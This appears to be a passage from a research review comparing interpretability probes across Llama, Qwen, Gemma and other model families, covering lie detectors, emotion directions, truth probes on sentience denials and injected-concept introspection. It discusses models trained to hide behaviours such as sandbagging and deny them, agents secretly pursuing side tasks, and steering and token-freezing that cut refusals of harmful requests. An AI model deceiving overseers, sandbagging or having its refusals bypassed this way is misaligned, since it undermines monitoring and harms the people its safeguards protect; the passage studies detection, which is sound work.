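| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Apollo's recipe scores well above chance in every model, which strongly supports "same score". Scores differ as much within a family as between families. Both probes tended to do better in more capable models. The gap between the two probes also varies by model. In Gemma-4-31B, Apollo's recipe scored 0.95 and Did-You-Lie only 0.68.

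The probes did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at mathematics, and to deny them when asked. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. Apollo's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and Did-You-Lie's from 0.81 to 0.65. Apollo's probe was also at chance when a prompt, without any fine-tuning, told a Qwen model to hide that it knew the user's gender, so training does not fully explain its poor performance. Did-You-Lie still scored 0.85 in that test. All the evidence on trained lying comes from Qwen models.

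Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it could still rank them to some extent, although its cut-off was nearly useless. The same problem can occur at a much higher AUROC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe in GLM-4.7-Flash detected falsification in recorded Gemini transcripts with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when its cut-off was set to flag at most 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

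### A deception probe carried between families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) transferred deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B without refitting them. It represented each activation as a list of 48 numbers, its cosine similarities to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts, so the same probe can be applied to every model. On honest answers and roleplayed lies about 24 facts, the six transfers averaged an AUROC of 0.933. When probes were trained on roleplayed lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, transfers between families still averaged 0.821.

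The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. This reversal suggests that prompt length or the filler outweighed any deception signal in Phi-3, though Nyoma leaves the cause open. He also steered Qwen along the deception direction, but it never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts. The study is small, and its evidence for transfer is strongest between Qwen and SmolLM2.

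### Anthropic's data from eight model families

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better examples of lying would improve lie detectors. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including denying an ability, agreeing with a mistaken user and inventing a reason for an answer. They recorded what a model said when asked neutrally, applied pressure, and had GPT-5 judge whether the new answer was a lie. This last step changed about a quarter of the labels.

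The data came from all eight families, but the detector results come mainly from Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The detectors were whole language models, not linear probes. Some were asked a question such as "Did you lie?", and others had extra training on labelled lies.

| Detector | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Qwen3-235B | 0.98–0.99 |
| Prompted | Gemma-3-27B | 0.46–0.80, depending on the lie and the prompt |
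| Fine-tuned, kinds of lie used in training | Gemma 3 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned, new kinds of lie | Gemma 3 | 0.70–0.75 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B gave inconclusive results, partly because prompting alone left little room for improvement. The failure to generalize was therefore shown only for Gemma, though it resembles what happened to the probes. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, while training on one kind of denied ability helped detect another. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. If fine-tuned models with access to the whole transcript also learn the surface features of a setting, the problem probably lies largely in the training data and not in the linearity of probes.

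### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI offer the best evidence that deception probes can generalize. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources and tested them in nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. Whether a statement is false can be determined from the transcript, so the labels are the same for every model. In tests where an agent secretly pursued a side task, most probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 in the largest model of each family, but every probe did far worse in the smallest.

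The scoring method may partly explain the success. It adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", then subtracts the probe's score after one fixed answer from its score after the other. If a multiple-choice format adds 3 to every score, the subtraction cancels it out. This could remove some of the format effects that may have reversed the roleplay probes.

Their most direct test of deception used Qwen3.6-27B models trained to have different hidden goals. Two models could deny the same goal in the same words when only one was lying, so no detector could succeed from the text alone. A small transformer used as a probe had AUROCs above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. However, the model's own probability of admitting the lie did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Linear probes were nearly as good as more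 complex ones in many of the other tests, but in Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 on the agent tasks, compared with 0.98 for the best probes.

It is less clear that variety in the training data produced these results. Performance kept rising with more transcripts, but each smaller training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the comparison varies only the amount of data. Kumar's probes did improve when he added styles. But when Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for Apollo's probe, the median across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains in some models and large losses in others. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not help their detectors with new kinds of lie. Training the same probe on one source, then five, then 28, with the total number of transcripts fixed, would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Including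 Llama and Gemma models and testing on Apollo's sandbagging data would also show whether broad training removes the reversal.

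## Emotion directions, sentience denials and injected concepts in open-weight models

Researchers can check a deception probe against what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie, but they have no known answer against which to check a model's description of its own internal state. Work on emotion directions avoids this problem by studying the activations without asking whether they amount to a feeling. Kaiser and Enderby apply truth probes to models' denials of sentience. In injection experiments, researchers alter the activations deliberately, so they know what a correct report would be. None of these methods can show whether a model has experiences.

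### Emotion directions in Claude, Llama and Qwen

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the commentary *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), these representations track how pleasant the conversation is and influence the model's output. Anthropic did not claim that Claude feels emotions. The commentary objects that Claude's representations are consistent, whereas human emotions have variable neural signatures, and that the representations do not reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Finding the same directions in another model family would show that they are not peculiar to Claude, but it would not answer these objections.

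In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in one Llama and two Qwen models. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is). Emotions plotted on these two axes form a rough circle. Sun and colleagues note that Sofroniew's team found a similar one in Claude.

They took texts labelled with one of 27 emotions and calculated a vector for each emotion as its mean difference from neutral texts. They also had each model rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words. They then found the main directions along which the vectors differ, and combined these into one axis that best predicted the valence ratings and another that best predicted the arousal ratings.

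| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence ratings | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with arousal ratings | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Circularity (layer) | 4.08 (5) | 3.13 (6) | 2.76 (24) |
| Harmful requests refused, no steering | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Refused, arousal +0.45 | about 5% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Refused, arousal +3 | – | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The correlations look similar in both families, but Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to the same 27 ratings, which makes high correlations easy to obtain. A better test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. Valence correlated with those ratings at up to 0.71 and arousal at only 0.23, so the arousal axis explains about 5% of the variation in them. Valence also has better support across families, since Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment probes, which detect something close to valence, kept most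 of their performance when transferred between Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The evidence that emotions form a circle is weaker in Qwen than in Llama. Circularity is the emotions' average distance from the centre of the fitted circle, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. Points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius R have an average distance of 2R/3 and a standard deviation of R/√18, so their circularity is about 2.83. By this measure, the emotions in Qwen3-14B are no closer to a ring than points scattered over a disc, and those in Qwen3-8B are only slightly closer.

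Steering along the arousal axis reduced refusals in all three models, while random directions had almost no effect in Llama. Sun and colleagues say that Qwen needs a push about seven times as strong for a comparable shift. Even then, the Qwen models' refusal rate fell by only 22.5 percentage points. Llama's fall to 5% is partly an artefact, because at that strength 29% to 71% of its outputs under arousal steering were no longer normal text. It is fairer to compare Qwen with Llama at +0.30, where Llama's refusal rate fell by 27 points. Qwen's push was ten times as strong as that and had a slightly smaller effect. This gap may only reflect the scale of the activations, since a push of fixed length has less effect in a model with larger activations.

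It is also unclear whether arousal is what changes refusals. Llama rated excitement as the most activated of the 27 emotions, yet adding the excitement direction raised refusals from 86.5% to 93.8%. Adding the directions for joy, anger and sadness raised them too. This could be because every emotion direction contains a shared difference between emotional and neutral text. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the emotion directions before fitting their axes, which would remove that shared part.

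They offer a different explanation for the steering effect. Arousal steering makes the words that tend to begin refusals, such as "I can't", less likely. When they froze the scores of 21 such words in Llama after the first output position, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0% without any steering. Freezing 21 random words had no effect. An emotion direction could therefore change behaviour through word choice, without anything like a change of mood.

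The emotion texts were written by people, so the directions represent emotion expressed in a text. The procedure cannot separate an emotion that the model attributes to a writer from an emotional state of its own. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that emotion remains detectable in the activations after hundreds of tokens, but this persistence does not separate the two either, because a model would also need to retain information about emotion to follow a story.

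### Truth probes applied to sentience denials

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models about their own consciousness and used truth probes to check the answers. They tested three Qwen3 models (0.6B to 32B), three Llama 3 models (3B to 70B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B). Their 51 general questions included "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?". They asked each question about the model itself, language models in general and humans, and added a negated version of each.

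They trained three kinds of probe (logistic regression, the mean difference and Bürger's TTPD) on questions of the same form with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A probe trained on these alone might predict whether the model is about to answer "yes", so they added copies of the questions with an instruction to always answer "yes" or to always answer "no". They also included questions about whether the model knows how to do harmful things, such as making illicit drugs. They assumed the true answer to these is "yes", although developers train models to deny it.

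The table shows the average probability of "yes" in each model's output, followed by the logistic probe's estimate of the probability that "yes" is true. All three models answered without written reasoning.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are sentient | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.93 |
| The model is sentient | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.06 |
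| The model is not sentient | 0.76, 0.65 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.48, 0.56 |

All three models attribute sentience to humans and mostly deny their own, and the logistic probe's classifications mostly match their answers. Kaiser and Enderby found no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful. Training the probe on the city and animal facts used in earlier truth studies gave nearly the same results for Qwen.

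The results are less consistent for negated questions. A consistent probe's estimates for a claim and its negation would add up to about 1. The actual sums are 1.07 in Llama, 0.72 in Qwen and 0.62 in GPT-OSS, so in the last two models the probe leans towards "no" however the question is worded.

Denials also vary with model size, but differently in each family. The probability that the model assigns in its output to being sentient falls from about 0.59 in the smallest Qwen model to about 0.05 in the 32B model with reasoning enabled. In Llama it rises from 0.06 in the 3B model to about 0.22 in the two larger ones. But the 3B model also gave a probability of only about 0.30 that humans are sentient, so it probably did not understand the questions.

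### Why the three probes disagree

The other two probes gave different results in Qwen3-32B. Both averaged below 0.5 on the negated questions about the model itself, which on its own would suggest that the model does not believe its denials. But when the model was instructed always to answer "yes", the mean difference probe's estimate that the model is sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, while the logistic probe's stayed below 0.25. Kaiser and Enderby therefore rely on the logistic probe, which was also more accurate on held-out questions with known answers.

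A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose the activations contain τ·t + o·u, where τ is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and o is +1 or −1 according to the answer the model is about to give. In the third of the training data with ordinary instructions, o equals τ. In the other two thirds, o is fixed at +1 or at −1. Averaging over all three gives a mean difference of:

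w = 2t + (2/3)u

The forced answers reduced the influence of the model's upcoming answer but did not remove it. If t and u are at right angles, changing the truth moves the score by 4|t|², and changing the answer moves it by (4/3)|u|². The answer therefore matters more than the truth when u is more than about 1.7 times as long as t. TTPD has the same weakness because it fits its truth direction by averaging in much the same way as the mean difference. Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel u. Yet on the role-played lies of Bürger's LLaMA3-8B, TTPD was the best of the three probes and logistic regression the worst, so a probe's performance in one setting is a poor guide to its performance in another.

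Kaiser and Enderby also tested whether the logistic probe can catch a false denial. They asked Qwen whether it knew about fraud, hacking and social engineering, topics that were not in the probe's training data. Qwen denied having the knowledge, but the probe's estimated probability that it did was close to 1. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-20B gave similar results. This is useful evidence, but the probe's training questions about drugs and violent crime used much the same wording, "you have knowledge about how…", and Kaiser and Enderby always assumed that the model had the knowledge. A probe could pass the test by recognizing that kind of question, which would not help it with questions about sentience.

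### What the sentience test cannot check

The test has every limit of truth probes, and its results also can't be checked against labels. Researchers can tell when a truth probe fails on arithmetic or sycophantic lies because they have labels for those statements. But nobody can label "I have subjective experiences" as true or false for a language model, or establish by other means whether the model believes it. Researchers therefore can't calculate an AUROC on these questions or distinguish a probe that works from one that gives reversed results.

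If a model represents its denials of sentience as false, but along a different direction from other falsehoods, a probe trained on statements about cities, animals and bruises would wrongly classify them as statements the model represents as true. Ying and colleagues found a similar separation in Llama, where post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. Post-training may also shape what models say about consciousness, so the concern is realistic for sentience denials, though there is no direct evidence that it applies to them. A probe could also make the opposite error and flag a sincere denial as false.

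The questions about humans provide a partial check on the probe, because the expected answer is known. Berg and colleagues had reported that models claim subjective experience more often after an instruction to attend to their own processing. With a similar prompt, Kaiser and Enderby found that the output probability of claiming sentience rose from 0.22 to 0.45 in Llama-3.1-70B, while the logistic probe's output hardly changed. But the probe's estimate that humans are sentient fell from 0.98 to 0.54 under the same prompt. The probe was therefore no longer reliable even on the easy questions, and its result does not establish that the new claims were insincere.

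When asked about the senses, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-20B often claimed to hear, touch or taste, and the logistic probe's average estimates of 0.54 and 0.63 were consistent with these claims. But the written reasoning of the Qwen and GPT-OSS models shows that they often took "you" to mean the user or people in general. The probe can at best detect whether a model accepts the question as the model interpreted it. Kaiser and Enderby also point out that a model can be truthful about its sentience and still be wrong.

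### Detecting injected concepts in Claude

When researchers inject a concept into a model, they know one fact about its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect an injected concept. He took the model's activations for a request to talk about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for that word. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the direction while the model processed the question, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept.

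Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so it does not seem to cause a general bias towards agreement. The base models' success rate was no higher than their false alarm rate.

Several groups have run similar tests in open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) uses 821 concepts in two of the largest open-weight models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a control that Lindsey's detection test lacked.

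| Model | Study | With an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | About 20% detected and named | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–54% detected, 1–14% named | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4–32% detected, 1–13% named | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | "Yes" has probability 0.3%, or 39.9% with a helpful document | 0.2%, or 0.8% |
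| Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B | Singh and colleagues | Reproduces Lindsey's pattern | Very few |
| Gemma 3 27B | Singh and colleagues | Largely reproduces it | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Singh and colleagues | Almost never reports an injection | – |

The basic effect therefore appears in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The percentages can't be used to rank the families, because Lindsey's figure is for the best setting, while Lederman and Mahowald's ranges cover different injection layers and exclude incoherent replies. They also found no false alarms, but in few trials, and with none in 30 the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since reported injection experiments in smaller models from the same three families.

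### Prompts that help one family and harm another

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, and stopped the injection before asking the question. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the model's stored representations of earlier tokens.

Given only a plain description of the experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost always answered "no". Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. Testing Llama only with the prompt tuned on Qwen would therefore have suggested that the effect does not replicate.

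The prompt may also explain the one clear failure in the table, Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh's test. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the same model, it scored only 55% with no document in the prompt but 79% to 94% with any of five documents, including one about gardening.

A model can answer "no" even when its activations contain a signal of the injection. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to get word probabilities at that layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection raised the probability of "yes" to nearly 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and the last few layers then suppressed it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw this late weakening in all three of their models, and Lederman and Mahowald saw it in both of theirs, making it one of the more consistent results across Qwen and Llama.

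The suppression may come from training models to refuse or to deny having internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which found that removing directions associated with refusal in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The same work found no detection in base models, in line with Lindsey's results for Claude.

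### Whether models know what was injected

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the models detect something but dispute that they recognize the concept. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer in Llama, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it.

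On this account, the correct names come from steering itself, because a model pushed towards "bread" eventually tends to mention bread. Two further results in Qwen support this. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly changed detection, but the model then mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in later layers. Correct names also took longer to appear, up to about 43 words compared with about 12 for wrong names.

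Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. After the injection had ended, they asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list. With nine concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 1.66 bits at a late layer under the best of 24 prompts. It nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". They concede that this may show only that traces of the injection persist, without the model recognizing them. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (a correlation of 0.68), but they found no significant relationship in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen2.5-72B.

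### Injected concepts or anything unusual

Detection of injected concepts may be less specific than it appears. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen made it answer "yes" to this question as often as to the question about itself. Even at a setting where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still regard the effect as real at the layers where the rates differed.

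Singh and colleagues object more generally that Lindsey's detection trials either had an injection or were entirely normal, so a model could succeed by reporting an injection whenever anything was unusual. A model that did so on 60% of unusual trials and never on normal ones would have a balanced accuracy of 80%, although it could not distinguish an altered activation from a strange prompt.

To test whether models can distinguish an injected concept from a manipulated prompt, researchers added trials without any injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama, Qwen and Gemma 3 27B all failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation reliably. Llama performed near chance and leaned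 towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from, so they do not treat confusion between the two sources as proof that models lack introspection. Success would not prove that monitoring occurs either, because a simple rule that reports an injection whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own thoughts.

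Injection at least ensures that a model cannot work out the answer from the prompt, which some other tests of self-knowledge fail to do. In one such test, models saw examples labelled by how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact over a conflicting claim, and had to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the initial token vectors of only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes matched or beat the published scores of both models tested. On one set of labels, for example, the probe's accuracy was 0.57 and Gemma 3 27B's was 0.48.

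Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the hidden signal in Qwen's later layers distinguishes an injection from a strange prompt. A linear probe trained on those layers could test this, and refitting it in Llama and Gemma would show whether the models that give the wrong answer still encode the right one.

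## Why the same probing recipe gives different results in different families

When a refitted probe works in a Llama model and fails in a Gemma model, the two models may encode the property differently, or the recipe may have suited one model's activations better than the other's. Researchers can check by changing parts of the recipe that have nothing to do with the property, such as the fitting method, the layer or the number format. If one of these changes restores the result, the original recipe caused the failure. If the probe fails under every reasonable variant, it becomes more likely that the models encode the property differently.

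### Activation scale

Sadeghi and Becker report within-class variances of about 0.01 per dimension in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which are standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. If Gemma's activations were simply Llama's multiplied by 700, a mean difference probe would have the same AUROC in both models, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

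Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the activations. To produce the same scores, a probe in the Gemma model needs weights 630 to 840 times smaller than one in Llama, so a penalty on the squared weights shrinks by a factor of 400,000 to 700,000. A researcher who copies the penalty setting from Llama to Gemma therefore fits an almost unpenalized probe. The setting can change a study's conclusion. In Qwen, Ying and colleagues saw truth directions move apart after post-training only when they used a stronger penalty.

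Steering with a vector of fixed length, as in the arousal experiments of Sun, Yan and colleagues, has the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker avoid it in both cases by setting λ to a multiple of each model's average variance and the steering vector's length to a fraction of the activation's length.

### One coordinate with most of the variance

Activations also vary much more along some coordinates than others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of "massive" activations, defined as those with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They stay in the same few coordinates whatever the text. In LLaMA-2-7B they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while in LLaMA-2-13B they occur only at the first token.

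Marks and Tegmark probe activations at the full stop that ends a single statement. According to Sun and colleagues, that token has massive activations in the 7B model but not in the 13B model. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in the 7B model had a standard deviation of 141, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for ordinary activations. If the other 4,095 coordinates each had a standard deviation of 0.5, this one coordinate would account for about 95% of the total variance. That might explain why the mean difference did worse than logistic regression in the 7B model but not in the 13B model. It can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-2-70B also has massive activations at full stops and the mean difference did well there.

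In some newer models, choosing a different token does not avoid the problem. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3-4B and 12B also occur at ordinary words such as "cold" and "polished".

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared 25 models using probes for grammatical features. The largest activations were about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models, a very small number of directions together accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The paper found no such concentration in Llama, OLMo-2 or Gemma 2. Gemma 3 does have a dominant coordinate, so two generations of one family can differ in this respect.

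In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity on three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. Each probe started from the mean difference between replies under two opposing instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. The raw mean difference was unusable for the Gemma probes and for the Qwen interest probe, because the separation between the two kinds of text collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers. They attribute this to Gemma 3 concentrating much of its variance in one coordinate, citing Abhishek Mishra's blog post *One coordinate breaks abliteration on Gemma-3* (September 2026). After they divided each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, all 32 probes separated the texts in the right direction.

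An example with two uncorrelated coordinates shows how this works:

| | Coordinate one | Coordinate two |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each class | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gap between the class averages | 5 | 2 |
| Weight in the raw mean difference | 5 | 2 |
| Weight after dividing by the variance | 0.0005 | 2 |

With the raw weights, the average scores of the two classes differ by 5 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 29. Scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(5² × 10,000 + 2² × 1) ≈ 500, so the classes are only 0.06 standard deviations apart. With the corrected weights, the gap is 0.0005 × 5 + 2 × 2 ≈ 4.0 and the standard deviation is √(0.0005² × 10,000 + 2² × 1) ≈ 2.0, so the classes are 2.0 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.52 to 0.92. The activations are the same in both cases, so a researcher who tried only the raw mean difference would wrongly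 conclude that this model barely encodes the property.

The example also suggests why the separation can reverse. Martorell and Bianchi evaluated each probe on 20 texts per class. With so few texts, chance alone typically makes the class averages along a coordinate differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, six times the real difference of 0.05 along coordinate one. A probe dominated by that coordinate would put the classes in the wrong order almost half the time. Massive activations often change little through the middle layers, so the same wrong order could persist across many of them.

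Dividing by the variance works here because the large variance lies along a single coordinate. If we rotated the example by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have a variance of about 5,000, and the division would leave the separation at 0.06. Linear discriminant analysis works in both cases because it uses the full covariance matrix.

### Why dominant coordinates also affect steering

Li and Subramani found that steering worked less well in the middle layers of models whose variance collapses there, although probes remained accurate. They judged steering by whether their own classifier changed its prediction, so the result does not directly show how steering affected the models' output.

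Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, offer a possible reason why some models resist steering. They argue that massive activations move a network's activations away from points where a small change would alter how the network processes them. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59% of predictions survived a small adversarial change to the input. That fell to 2% when they zeroed the four largest activations, but only to 57% when they zeroed four random ones. Zeroing the largest four also cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the lost stability. If the argument holds in larger models, a direction could steer weakly in Gemma or Qwen for reasons unrelated to the property it encodes.

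Removing the massive activations from a running model is a risky remedy, and its effect varies widely between models. Owen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing them with their average left perplexity unchanged in LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. An experiment that deletes a direction containing one of these coordinates could therefore ruin one model and hardly affect another. Excluding the coordinate from the probe's weights does not change the model.

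### Layer and token position

Researchers either use the same relative depth in every model or search for the best layer in each. Sadeghi and Becker used a fixed depth, and in every model its AUROC, averaged over their three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. But they tested those probes on data similar to the training data. The choice of layer matters more on new kinds of data, as with negation in the Llama model that Poulis and colleagues tested and reply styles in Gemma 3 27B, which Kumar tested.

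Searching for the best layer can also make results differ between models. For their interest probe, Martorell and Bianchi selected layer 16 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B and layer 48 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. Layer 48 was the last one they searched in the 27B model, so a better layer may lie beyond it. The layer they selected for their wellbeing probe in Qwen was also at the edge of the search range. They chose each layer using the same 40 texts on which they reported the probe's separation, which they acknowledge makes the reported separation optimistic. With 20 texts per class, a separation of 2 standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.4. The interest probes' separations ranged from 1.70 to 2.56 across the eight models, and chance could account for much of that range.

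A chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, determines which token comes last. Sadeghi and Becker gave their instruction-tuned models raw text without a template, so their probes read the end of an answer or review. With a template, the last token before a reply is a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The available evidence on how much this matters is indirect, because it doesn't compare the same probe with and without a template. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question about correctness and a cue to answer it rotated the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B by almost 90 degrees.

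Martorell and Bianchi's main experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on where the probe is read. After each turn of 100 conversations per model, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with the probe's average score over the reply before the question, and with its score at the marker that opened the answer. Where the rating and the probe had a significant positive association, the average over the earlier reply explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating, and the score at the marker explained 13.6%.

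The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply. A researcher who read the probe only after the question might conclude that the models' ratings reflect their internal states moderately well, but would find almost no relationship by reading it before the question in the same models and conversations.

Activations, especially in Gemma, also depend on whether the input starts with the beginning-of-sequence token that many models expect. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when they included this token. In Gemma 3, the massive activations remained without it but were much smaller. All the Gemma models also predicted text less well without it. Two teams could therefore measure quite different activations from the same model, layer and sentences if only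 one team's software adds the token.

### Number formats, prompts and labels

The number format used to store activations can cause a failure in one family only. A common 16-bit format, float16, cannot represent numbers above about 65,500. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision because the models' activations exceeded this limit, while most of the other models worked in float16. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much larger range, but its neighbouring values near 40,000 are 256 apart, so it rounds away most small differences in a coordinate of that size.

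Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Martorell and Bianchi used 4-bit versions of all eight models. They list this as a limitation because it could affect both the probes and the ratings, but they did not measure the effect. Six of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and should fit at 16 bits on the larger of their two graphics cards, so they could have checked the effect on those six.

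Researchers often adjust prompts on one model and then apply them to others. Martorell and Bianchi tuned the instructions for their probes on the 3B Llama model. Their three weakest validation results came from Llama 1B and Qwen 7B, but this is poor evidence that tuning helped, because three weak results spread at random among eight models would all miss the 3B model about two thirds of the time. The evidence from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues is stronger, because a document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B report injected concepts lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy to below chance.

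When a probe's labels come from a model's own answers, its score can differ between models even if their activations are the same. The imaginary confidence probe that detected only fame had an AUROC of 0.80 in a model that was right on 80% of questions about famous people and 20% of those about obscure people. If a second model had identical activations but got 70% and 30% right, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.70. The drop would come entirely from the second model's different pattern of errors.

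Model-specific labels can also be wrong at different rates across families. Many of the replies Kumar labelled deceptive were correct answers. Some families probably follow instructions to lie more closely than others, so the same script can mislabel fewer training examples in one family than in another.

### Differences that are probably real

Some differences between families are hard to attribute to the recipe, most clearly the rate at which truth probes improve with model size. Wu and Wei used the same statements for every family and chose a layer separately in each model, yet probe error fell much faster with size in Qwen3.5 than in Ministral-3. Their second kind of probe also improved least in Ministral-3. The differences could still come from how much the models know rather than how they encode truth.

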